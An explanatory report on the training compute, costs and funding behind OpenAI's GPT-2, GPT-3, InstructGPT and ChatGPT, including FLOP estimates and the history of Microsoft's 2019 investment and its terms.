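# Capital and compute behind early large language models, 2019 to 2022

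## What a training run needs, and the steps from GPT-2 to ChatGPT

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation to produce sentences and pages. Between 2019 and 2022, the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI built the models GPT-2, GPT-3, InstructGPT and finally ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try for free. Some of the progress came from better methods. Much of the rest came from doing the same kind of calculation many more times, on more chips, at a cost that soon reached millions of dollars. Progress therefore also depended on who had the money and the machines, and on when they decided that a bigger run was worth paying for.

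### What training does

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers inside the program. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them and GPT-3 had 175 billion. They start out random, so the model produces gibberish at first. Training is the process of adjusting them.

Training starts with text, which a program first splits into short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks, called tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) counted about 1.4 tokens per word in a large collection of web pages. The computer runs a passage through the model, which produces, at every position, a probability for each token that might come next. The loss is a number that measures how badly these predictions fit the real text, and it is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually followed. The computer then works backwards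 through the model to find which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss. It moves every parameter a little in that direction and repeats the process with new text.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to its announcement of the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The model could also summarise, translate and answer questions, though not well, without any training aimed at those tasks.

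The cycle ran on a larger scale for GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that training used up to 3.2 million tokens for each adjustment of the parameters, or about 1,560 passages of 2,048 tokens, and 300 billion tokens in all. That works out to about 94,000 adjustments, or slightly more because the early batches were smaller.

Training a large language model takes many accelerators, processors built for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks. In these years that mostly meant Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's own tensor processing units (TPUs). Many are needed partly for speed, but memory is the harder limit. Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a technical overview for the cloud company Lambda, estimated that GPT-3's parameters would take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each, while the largest GPU memory Li considered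 was 48 gigabytes. OpenAI therefore had to split the model itself, dividing single matrix multiplications between chips and assigning different layers to different chips, so each chip constantly needed results from others. The links that carry this traffic are called the interconnect, and without a fast one, ten thousand GPUs would have been close to useless for the job. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on part of a high-bandwidth cluster that Microsoft provided.

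### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A simple rule gives the total for a run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Kaplan and colleagues explain where the 6 comes from. In the forward calculation, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward calculation takes about twice as many, which adds 4. The rule leaves out some of the computation for attention, the operation by which the model relates the tokens of a passage to one another, but Brown and colleagues put that at typically under 10% of the total. The FLOP counts in *Introspective X Training* (2026) still use this rule.

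For GPT-3, the calculation is 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Papers of the time expressed such large numbers in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Brown and colleagues used the more precise figure of 174.6 billion parameters and got 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

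"Training tokens" here means tokens processed, which can differ a lot from the number in the dataset. GPT-3 processed less than half of its largest source, a filtered crawl of the web, but went through English Wikipedia 3.4 times. Li estimated GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training data at roughly 10 billion tokens, so one pass would have taken 6 × 1.5 billion × 10 billion = 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about one petaflop/s-day. Brown and colleagues put GPT-2's training at "tens of petaflop/s-days". If both figures are right, GPT-2 must have gone through its dataset tens of times.

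By the same rule, models of quite different sizes can take the same compute to train, so a parameter count alone is a poor guide to the compute used. Brown and colleagues compared a mid-sized member of the GPT-3 family, with 2.7 billion parameters, and the earlier model RoBERTa-Large, with 355 million. Both took around 50 petaflop/s-days, because RoBERTa-Large processed nearly seven times as many tokens. Compute also depends on how many of a model's parameters are in use. Google's Switch Transformer had 1.5 trillion, more than eight times as many as GPT-3, but activated only about 0.1% of them for any one token, and its training took about a quarter of GPT-3's compute.

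### From arithmetic to days, and from days to money

Every accelerator has a peak speed, the number of operations a second that it could do if nothing ever held it up. In a real run plenty does: chips wait for data from memory, or for each other. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves on average, and it enters the formula for time:

time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

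*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) lists 10,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs for GPT-3, each with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second and a measured speed of 24.6 trillion, or just under 20% utilisation. At the measured speed, 10,000 chips do 2.46 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and take 14.8 days to complete the 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP needed to train GPT-3, which matches the duration the paper gives. At peak speed, they would have taken about three days.

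The 14.8-day duration was probably calculated rather than recorded. OpenAI supplied its own measurements of the speed per chip and the total FLOP, but Patterson and colleagues do not list the duration among those measurements. Dividing the total FLOP by the combined speed of the chips gives exactly 14.8 days.

Outsiders estimating a training run usually have to guess its utilisation. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended 30% for large language models, though they were unsure of the best value. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute behind AI systems, gives 30 to 50% as typical for large distributed runs. The four large Google models in Patterson and colleagues' comparison work out at 28 to 39%. Assuming 30% for GPT-3 would have given a run of under ten days, a third too short. GPT-3's run was inefficient by these standards, which added to its cost. At Google's rates of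 utilisation, OpenAI could have done the same training with perhaps half to two-thirds as many chips of the same peak speed.

Multiplying a training run's chip-hours by an hourly price gives an estimate of its cost. Ten thousand chips running for 14.8 days use about 3.6 million chip-hours. Soon after the GPT-3 paper appeared, Li estimated the cost without access to OpenAI's measurements. Assuming 28 trillion operations a second, Li found that a single V100 would need 355 years to train the model, which would cost $4.6 million at Lambda's rental price of $1.50 an hour. The assumed speed was within 15% of the one OpenAI had measured, but the price was what a Lambda customer would have paid and is a poor guide to what OpenAI paid.

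All these figures describe the final training run, which produced the published model. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes that this is the usual way of counting. It leaves out experiments, failed attempts and salaries. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that it often takes many tries to set everything up correctly, and add that nobody outside a laboratory can check what it reports about those tries. They cite one automated search for better model designs that used about as much compute as the final training.

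The GPT-3 paper gives a partial measure of the compute OpenAI used beyond the largest training run. OpenAI trained eight sizes of the model, and the seven smaller ones add up to about 516 petaflop/s-days, or 14% of the compute used for the largest. Unpublished experiments may have used much more. The paper also shows that OpenAI could not readily repeat the largest run. A bug in the software for removing test questions from the training text let some of them through, but Brown and colleagues found it only after training and left the model as it was because retraining would have cost too much.

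### The four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It released only a small version that day because it was concerned about misuse, then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full 1.5-billion-parameter model on 5 November 2019. February is the better date for this step because the full model already existed. OpenAI also wrote in the announcement that it expected performance to improve further with more compute and data, an early form of the argument for spending more.

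That was a hunch with some evidence behind it. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, turned it into a forecast. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along a smooth power-law curve as compute rose. With compute well divided between model size and text, ten times as much lowered the loss by about 11%, and the curve showed no sign of flattening in the range they tested. OpenAI could now estimate the loss of a much larger run before paying for it, which gave it a reason to spend. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks. The curve was fitted to experiments, and no theory guaranteed that it would continue.

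GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters. Training it took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, roughly a hundred times as much as GPT-2. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish used the scaling laws they had helped develop to help decide how large the model and its training text should be. The scaling curve held over another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight bend.

InstructGPT, by contrast, took OpenAI very little compute. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from the finished GPT-3 and trained it further, a procedure called fine-tuning. They first trained it on examples of good answers written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked the model's answers from best to worst, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would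 prefer. They used the second model's scores as a reward in further training of the first. For the largest version, training on examples took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and training on rewards took 60, together under 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

The effect was large for the money spent. Contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3. The contractors worked for OpenAI and followed its instructions, but a separate group who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

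OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) appeared on 27 January 2022, when the InstructGPT models became the default for paying customers. An earlier version had been running in a trial since January 2021. Any explanation of what held InstructGPT back depends on which date is meant, because a one-year difference is large for this period.

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 (AIwire, 2022). OpenAI (2022) said it used the same training method as InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection, chiefly that human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. OpenAI started from a model in the newer GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022 on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It gave neither a parameter count nor a compute figure, so there is less to measure for this step than for the earlier ones. But the expensive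 part of the work was over at least half a year before the release.

| Step | Date | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | tens of petaflop/s-days |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3,640 petaflop/s-days |
| InstructGPT | January 2022 (trial version January 2021) | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days for the two stages of the largest version, on top of GPT-3's |
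| ChatGPT | November 2022 | unpublished | unpublished |

Each step needed a method that worked, enough fast chips joined by a good interconnect, the money to pay for them, and someone who controlled that money and was willing to spend it this way. The requirement met last set the date. It was the binding constraint, because meeting any of the others earlier would not have made the step happen sooner. For each step, the question is which requirement was met last.

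The requirements depend on one another, so answering the question takes more than lining up four dates. Money buys chips only if chips are for sale. Ideas can depend on compute and money too. Kaplan and colleagues could find the scaling laws only by training a great many models, which took compute that somebody had already agreed to pay for.

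## How OpenAI looked for computing money, and why Microsoft changed its mind

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that depended on donations. Elon Musk was its main early donor and co-chaired it with Sam Altman, who later became its chief executive. By 2017 its researchers wanted far more computing than the donations could buy, and Altman asked Microsoft to provide most of it at Microsoft's expense. Microsoft, led by Satya Nadella, refused. Less than two years later, in July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, still under Nadella.

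Much of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from two court cases, the US government's antitrust case against Google and Musk's suit against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft over OpenAI's turn away from its nonprofit origins. Testimony in Musk's suit ended in May 2026. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, went through more than 200 documents from that suit and cautioned that the latest batch was a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. OpenAI (2024) was also selective, publishing emails to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company too. Neither side was trying to explain Microsoft's decision, so the record is better evidence for prices and dates than for motives.

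### Two discounts

OpenAI used Amazon's cloud before Microsoft's. Nadella had seen Amazon's cloud among the donors and, hours after the founders announced OpenAI, asked colleagues whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part. In August 2016 Microsoft staff prepared a slide deck on winning OpenAI as a customer. According to the deck, OpenAI was running its research at Amazon under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million, and the contract was up for renewal that September. The staff justified a discount as marketing, arguing that OpenAI's name would draw attention to Azure's new GPU service and bring in developers and startups.

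In late August Altman told Musk that Microsoft would make a "$50 million compute donation" over three years. He complained that Amazon had become difficult about its terms, especially the marketing commitments, and that its technology wasn't that good. OpenAI and Microsoft announced the switch to Azure in November 2016.

Brett Tanzer, a Microsoft executive, later described the terms in an email that appears in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*. OpenAI had agreed to pay $10 million for $60 million of Azure services. It paid 24 cents per GPU-hour, against a list price of $1.15. Altman's $50 million probably refers to the same deal, because $60 million of services for $10 million amounts to a gift of $50 million.

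Microsoft expected to lose $15 million on the deal over three years, which implies that the services would cost it about $25 million to provide. But OpenAI soon used them faster than the forecast assumed, and by late summer 2017 Tanzer expected it to use up the three-year allowance in half the time.

### Why the laboratory wanted so much more

In June 2017, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, explained the growing need for computing power to Musk in an email that OpenAI later released. In the past, he wrote, a large cluster let a laboratory run more experiments at once but could not make any single experiment much bigger, so a university group with a few machines could still compete with Google. Recently, several groups had worked out how to spread one experiment over hundreds of GPUs, which let them run an experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time. Sutskever attributed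 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly, and thought that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within a month or two.

A month later Sutskever proposed that OpenAI go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. Buying them would cost at most $12 million, and running them would cost $5–6 million over the next year. Spending would then have to rise exponentially each year. Sutskever thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities, might take less than $10 billion of hardware.

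While it lasted, the Azure discount probably made renting from Microsoft cheaper than owning GPUs. Running 5,000 GPUs around the clock for a year would have cost about $50 million at the Azure list price and $10.5 million at the price OpenAI paid. Buying them would have cost up to $18 million in the first year. The comparison is rough because the GPUs Sutskever had in mind may not have been the same model as Azure's. At that rate of use, OpenAI would also have used up the whole 2016 deal in about a year.

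OpenAI needed the computing power for a program that played Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. The program learned by playing against itself. By June 2017 each experiment already used more than a thousand processor cores, even though it covered only a simplified version with one player on each side. On 11 August 2017 the program beat the world's best players at that version. The full game would need fewer but much larger experiments.

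### The $300 million request

Musk had already raised the full game with Nadella. In a June 2017 call, he asked for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs and came away thinking that Microsoft would probably agree. In August, after the win, Altman wrote to Nadella and gave a figure of about $300 million at Azure list prices. He added that OpenAI could find some of the money, but not that much.

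That was about nine times OpenAI's income of $33 million for the year. Musk had given about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*. Open Philanthropy, another large donor, had recommended a grant of $30 million over three years (*OpenAI General Support*, 2017). If Microsoft had repeated the 2016 terms, OpenAI's one-sixth share would have been $50 million, still more than its income that year.

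Nadella forwarded the request to Microsoft's cloud managers. According to emails quoted by PC Gamer, one of them, Jason Zander, was inclined to say yes if the deal broke even or lost little enough to count as a marketing expense. Microsoft's publicity staff objected because they took Nadella's earlier guidance to mean that the company did not want to be seen supporting machines that beat humans. Zander thought they were reading it too literally.

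A few days later Zander reported that the deal would lose about $150 million, which made it a "non-starter". Tanzer was to tell Altman that the numbers were huge even for Microsoft.

Altman then made a smaller proposal, in which OpenAI would work with Microsoft's Xbox games division and share its technology and intellectual property in return for $35–50 million more in Azure credits. The Xbox team liked the idea but would not pay for it. The price had little to do with this second refusal. Microsoft could have had access to OpenAI's technology for a fraction of what it later invested, but no division valued it enough to take the deal.

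OpenAI took the Dota project to Google's cloud, GeekWire reports. At about the same time, it lost its main donor, Musk. He had been negotiating with Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, over a for-profit company that could raise more capital, and he wanted a majority of the shares and initial control. When Sutskever and Brockman objected on 20 September 2017, Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury in 2026 that Musk had been giving $5 million a quarter until then, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

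### What OpenAI spent

Brockman testified on 5 May 2026 that OpenAI spent roughly $30 million on computing in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). The nonprofit's tax filings do not support that figure. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* lists total expenses of $28.7 million for 2017, including salaries. The following year's filing, reproduced in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, splits the 2017 total into $15.8 million for staff and $12.9 million for everything else. Computing therefore cost less than $12.9 million, since that amount also covered rent and legal fees.

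| Year | Income | Total spending | Cloud computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.3 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | under $12.9 million |
| 2018 | $50.0 million | $51.5 million | $30.6 million |

The cloud bill for 2018 was $30.6 million, so the most likely explanation is that Brockman gave the right amount for the wrong year. He may instead have valued the computing closer to its list price. By that measure, OpenAI was using about $40 million of Azure services a year and paying a sixth of that. Either way, the filings are the better guide to what OpenAI paid. They show that its cloud bill grew thirteenfold in two years and made up 59% of all its spending by 2018.

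Li's $4.6 million estimate for the final GPT-3 run is only 15% of what OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2018. Experiments would have added to the cost, and a suitable cluster might not have been available to rent, but the comparison suggests that OpenAI could have afforded a single run of GPT-3's size even before Microsoft invested. However, it could not afford to keep multiplying its computing every year.

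OpenAI's 2018 income of $50.0 million held up partly because it included a $20 million gift that a donor had pledged in 2017 and paid in 2018. At the end of 2018 the nonprofit had $18.9 million in cash, enough for four or five months at that year's rate of spending. Yet on 17 December Altman had told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth.

Altman was probably counting money from investors. In January 2018 Brockman had written to Musk that the people OpenAI was talking to had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. By the end of that year OpenAI was raising $500 million for a new "capped-profit" company, which would limit what its investors could earn. Musk, who had left the board in February, thought even several hundred million would not be enough. He wrote on 26 December that OpenAI needed billions a year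 immediately or should forget it.

### The doubts of January 2018

Meanwhile, Microsoft was deciding whether to keep OpenAI as a customer. By January 2018 Tanzer had told Altman that he was struggling to find anyone inside the company to sponsor a bigger deal, and Altman had begun looking elsewhere. Nadella asked his executives for their views. He wrote that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was close to big breakthroughs towards AGI, and that the laboratory was clearly pushing AI further than any of Microsoft's own teams or customers. But Microsoft was only renting out hardware at a discount, and learned nothing from the arrangement that helped its own work.

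Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, did not believe that a breakthrough was imminent and could not see what the company would get for more money. He wrote that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, agreed that the deal made no financial sense. He had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no sign of a breakthrough. Eric Horvitz, later Microsoft's chief scientist, had tried without much success to interest Brockman in AI that extends human abilities instead of AI that beats people at games.

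Shum also described OpenAI's research as two main streams, games such as Dota 2 and robots that learn by observation. None of the executives mentions language in the passages that GeekWire and PC Gamer published. At that point they had little reason to connect OpenAI's work with search, email or anything else Microsoft sold.

The arguments for carrying on were mostly defensive. Scott worried that OpenAI would move to Amazon and disparage Azure on the way out. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would leave, then produce a big innovation and share it with a competitor. He wrote that to walk away, Microsoft had to be convinced that OpenAI would never create unique and valuable intellectual property. The executives were not convinced of that, but they also did not think the chance of OpenAI creating it was worth the price.

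In March 2018 Scott heard that OpenAI was planning a commercial arm, and asked colleagues whether its big donors knew. According to GeekWire, he explained his reaction in court in May 2026, saying that OpenAI had recently left Azure for Google and that he feared talks with it would be a distraction while Microsoft and OpenAI were both behind Google in AI. His attitude softened later in 2018, at a dinner with Altman where he learned about the capped-profit structure and the $500 million round. One of the investors was Reid Hoffman, a member of Microsoft's board and the donor Scott said he had been wondering about. By Scott's account, Microsoft was still far from committing and had technical, financial and legal checks to do.

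### Scott's email and the board memo

By June 2019 Scott was arguing for an investment he would have dismissed eighteen months earlier. *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email exchange that became an exhibit in the Google case, gives the best contemporary account of why. On the morning of 12 June, Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder. He said he had been wrong to be highly dismissive of OpenAI and Google's two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, while they were competing over games. They had since used the infrastructure behind the games, he wrote, to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

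Scott's evidence was Microsoft's attempt to reproduce BERT-large, a language model whose design Google had published in 2018. The model had about 340 million parameters, less than a quarter of GPT-2's, but Microsoft took about six months to train its own copy because its infrastructure was inadequate. Google had built BERT at least six months before Microsoft started, so it had a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models before Microsoft had a working copy.

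Microsoft, whose search engine Bing competes with Google's, could already see the results. One measure it used to compare how well the two answered questions had shifted ten percentage points in Google's favour, and Scott credited models like BERT. He thought Microsoft had very good people, but its core deep-learning teams were small and had learned to limit their ambitions. Even with more resources, they would need time to learn to work at scale. He judged Microsoft to be several years behind.

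Nadella replied that evening and copied in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. He wrote that it was a very good email that explained why he wanted to do the deal and why Microsoft would then make sure its infrastructure staff delivered.

Later that month Scott and Hood formally asked Microsoft's board to approve $1 billion for OpenAI. In a confidential memo described by GeekWire, they repeated the warning that Google had pulled ahead with its own training infrastructure and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. They argued that building a programme without OpenAI would be slow and risky because of gaps in experience and talent. Scott also wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, a customer whose demands would show Microsoft's engineers what to build. Google had such a customer in its own research laboratories. The board approved the investment, which gave Microsoft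 exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to its technology.

### What changed between the refusal and the investment

Scott's email became the best-known explanation of Microsoft's change of mind when the court released it in 2024. In the *Fortune* article *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, Confino (2024) wrote that the exchange ultimately kick-started Microsoft's AI investment. That is unlikely, because Altman told Musk in December 2018, six months before Scott wrote, that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. Nadella's reply also reads as if he had already made up his mind. Gates had not, which may be why Scott addressed the email to him as well.

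The exhibit is also incomplete, with two of its four pages and parts of the others blacked out. Its number begins with "DX", the usual mark of a defendant's exhibit, so Google's lawyers probably submitted it. A rival's admission that it had fallen behind through its own weaknesses would have been obviously useful to them. Fear of Google was clearly one of Scott's reasons, but how much it mattered compared with the redacted reasons is unknown.

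Nadella gave a different emphasis in a deposition for Musk's suit. According to GeekWire's summary, he and Scott drove the decision after concluding that OpenAI's work on large language models, built on the transformer design that Google researchers had introduced in 2017, was more promising than other approaches. He testified years later as head of a defendant company, after the investment had succeeded. But his account fits what the executives wrote at the time. In January 2018 they saw OpenAI as a laboratory that worked on games and robots, and in June 2019 Scott was writing about language models and their use in search and email.

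In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI at the time, describes the last meeting before Microsoft invested. He flew to Seattle with Altman and OpenAI's chief financial officer to present to Nadella, Scott and Hood. Luan's job was to explain the research and demonstrate a slightly bigger version of GPT-2, which the team had finished a day or two before the flight. He had prepared examples, but he also had to let Nadella and Scott type whatever they liked into the model, and the prospect kept him up all night.

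The podcast's introduction credits this demonstration with producing the investment. Luan claimed less, and he gave no date for the meeting. A final pitch comes at the end of a negotiation, so the demonstration more likely reassured people who were already close to agreeing. Still, anyone in the room could test GPT-2 on a subject of their own. OpenAI could not have offered that kind of evidence in 2017, because a Dota match showed only that a program could play Dota.

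The BERT episode explains Microsoft's reversal better than the structure or price of the deal does. The capped-profit company did make an investment possible, where before the two sides could only negotiate a discount, and Hood expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure revenue would be worth far more to Microsoft than any capped return. But Altman had already offered to share OpenAI's technology in 2017, for much less money, and Microsoft had declined. Zander had also pointed out in 2017 that work on this scale would be a good "forcing function" for Azure's fleet of machines, but he would not accept a $150 million loss for it. Microsoft had more reason to value that pressure after the BERT episode, because it had seen what its infrastructure could not do.

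Gates accepted much of the diagnosis, but according to Nadella's deposition, he was clear that Microsoft should build the capability itself instead of placing such a large bet on another organisation. Scott answered that Microsoft lacked the people and the experience. The six months it had spent copying a published model were good evidence for that, but weaker evidence that Microsoft could not have caught up by spending the same billion on its own teams, which nobody tried. Nadella chose to fund OpenAI and push his own infrastructure engineers at the same time.

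## What Microsoft's investment consisted of

Microsoft and OpenAI announced their deal on 22 July 2019. In its press release, Microsoft (2019) listed three terms. The companies would jointly build new supercomputing technology for Azure, OpenAI would move its services there, and Microsoft would become OpenAI's "preferred partner" for selling new technology. The release mentioned the $1 billion investment only in the subheading and did not specify how Microsoft would pay it or what rights it would get as an investor.

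Regulators and lawsuits later revealed more about the investment. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent fifteen months examining whether Microsoft had come to control OpenAI. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) identifies two contracts from July 2019, one on joint development and sales and the other on Microsoft's position as an investor. The CMA removed many details at the companies' request.

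### The terms

Fortune (2019) reported that the $1 billion went to OpenAI LP, the capped-profit company OpenAI had created in March, and that the partnership also covered the nonprofit. The investment was about nineteen times what OpenAI had spent in 2018. According to GeekWire, the deal also included an option for a second $1 billion, which neither company mentioned in its announcement.

In return, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) presented this as part of a plan to develop a hardware and software platform with Microsoft. The exclusivity also meant that Microsoft would receive any money OpenAI raised from others and spent on cloud computing.

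OpenAI wrote that it intended to license some of its technology because building a product would have meant "changing our focus". Greg Brockman, by then OpenAI's chairman, told Fortune that OpenAI had the option but no obligation to license any given technology. The 2019 contracts went further. The CMA found that they made Microsoft solely responsible for commercialising what came out of the partnership. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI could withhold a technology but could not sell it itself.

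The licence excluded AGI, and Microsoft would lose access to later models if OpenAI's board declared that OpenAI had built AGI. Until then, Microsoft's rights were broad. In September 2020, after news that Microsoft had exclusively licensed GPT-3, Musk complained that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Microsoft executives met the next month and discussed the perception that Microsoft effectively owned OpenAI.

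Microsoft also got a say in what the contracts called "Major Decisions". These included changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution, according to GeekWire, which cited an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019. They needed approval from a majority of the investors, weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so none of them could happen without its consent.

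If Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85% of the capital, OpenAI had raised only about $176 million from other investors. Altman had told Scott in 2018 that OpenAI was raising $500 million, so either the round had closed well short of that or much of the money had not yet arrived.

Microsoft contributed most of the capital but did not become the majority owner. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, quotes Brockman as calling Microsoft's stake "significant but not majority". Microsoft probably lacked a majority because employees and the nonprofit also had claims on the company. Microsoft could have appointed a director to the nonprofit's board but never did.

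Musk's lawyers argued in 2026 that the approval rights amounted to control. Michael Wetter, who works on Microsoft's corporate deals, testified that the company had never rejected a request, GeekWire reported. The judge later dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "material influence" over OpenAI from 2019, meaning it could affect OpenAI's commercial policy but not determine it. Microsoft accepted that description, though OpenAI had at first denied that Microsoft had material influence.

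### A return with a ceiling

A nonprofit has no owners, so it cannot offer investors a share of its profits. When it announced OpenAI LP in March, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. The new company could sell stakes, but it capped each investor's return at a multiple of their investment, fixed in advance. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Any profit beyond what OpenAI owed its investors and employees would go to the nonprofit.

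The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including payouts. Investors signed an agreement that the mission came first, even if that cost them some or all of their stake. OpenAI said it was not building commercial products and hoped to work out how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI".

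Microsoft invested after the first round, and OpenAI declined to tell Kahn what Microsoft's cap was. On 14 July 2019 Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote to Nadella, Scott and others that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, so she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She presumably meant that OpenAI would have to become more valuable than most listed companies before the cap limited its investors' returns.

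A Microsoft board memo from January 2023 put the return on the company's $13 billion of investments in OpenAI at $92 billion, GeekWire reported from the trial. US regulators later cited press reports of a $92 billion cap. That is about seven times the money invested, averaged over three rounds. A footnote in the memo raised the figure by 20% a year from 2025, which would roughly double it in four years. The companies removed the cap when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

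The cap limited Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits but not the Azure revenue that Hood was counting on. A successful OpenAI would need a great deal of computing, and the exclusivity clause sent all of that spending to Microsoft, whether or not OpenAI ever made a profit. In court, Nadella listed payments for Azure, a share of profits and a return on equity as separate sources of income, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

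Hood was right that the Azure business could become very large. When the cap ended in 2025, OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services, and it valued Microsoft's stake of about 27% at $135 billion. Comparing these figures overstates Azure's value to Microsoft, which has to pay for the machines out of the $250 billion. In the first few years, nearly all the money OpenAI could spend on Azure had come from Microsoft.

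### Cash or credits

Cloud credits are a right to use a provider's computers up to a stated value, given in place of cash. In the week of the announcement, reporters asked whether the $1 billion would take that form. According to TechTarget's *Microsoft and OpenAI deal fuels AI products, services on Azure*, a Microsoft spokesman said none of the money would be cloud credits but declined to say what form it would take. Kahn called it a cash investment, some of which might return to Microsoft as cloud purchases.

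Later reports seem to contradict the spokesman. The Information, which had seen internal data, reported that the deal included many Azure credits that let OpenAI train its models "practically for free". OpenAI had therefore brought in hardly any revenue as an Azure customer. In *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI*, Bass (2023) cites two people familiar with Microsoft's January 2023 investment who said that much of its value would be Azure computing, as with the previous investment.

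The US Federal Trade Commission's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), written by staff with access to company documents that reporters did not have, uses the term "circular spending" for deals that require an AI developer to spend much of a cloud company's investment on that company's own services. The report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI together with Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, a rival laboratory, and obscures details to protect trade secrets, so it cannot establish what happened in 2019. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft OpenAI partnership raises antitrust concerns, FTC says* (2025) applies the finding directly to Microsoft, reporting that much of its support for OpenAI came through Azure credits.

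A small example shows why the two forms are hard to tell apart, and why the difference matters less than it seems to. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that Microsoft invests $100 in OpenAI, and that computing with a list price of $100 costs Microsoft $40 to supply. (The $40 is close to Microsoft's own forecast for its 2016 deal with OpenAI, which implied a cost of about $42 per $100 at list price.)

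| | $100 of credits | $100 in cash, spent on Azure | $100 in cash, spent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from Microsoft to OpenAI | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Cash from OpenAI back to Microsoft | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Microsoft's cost of supplying the computing | $40 | $40 | $0 |
| Microsoft's net cost | $40 | $40 | $100 |
| Azure revenue | little or none | up to $100 | none |
| What OpenAI records | $100 raised, $100 spent on computing | $100 raised, $100 spent on computing | $100 raised, $100 spent on other things |

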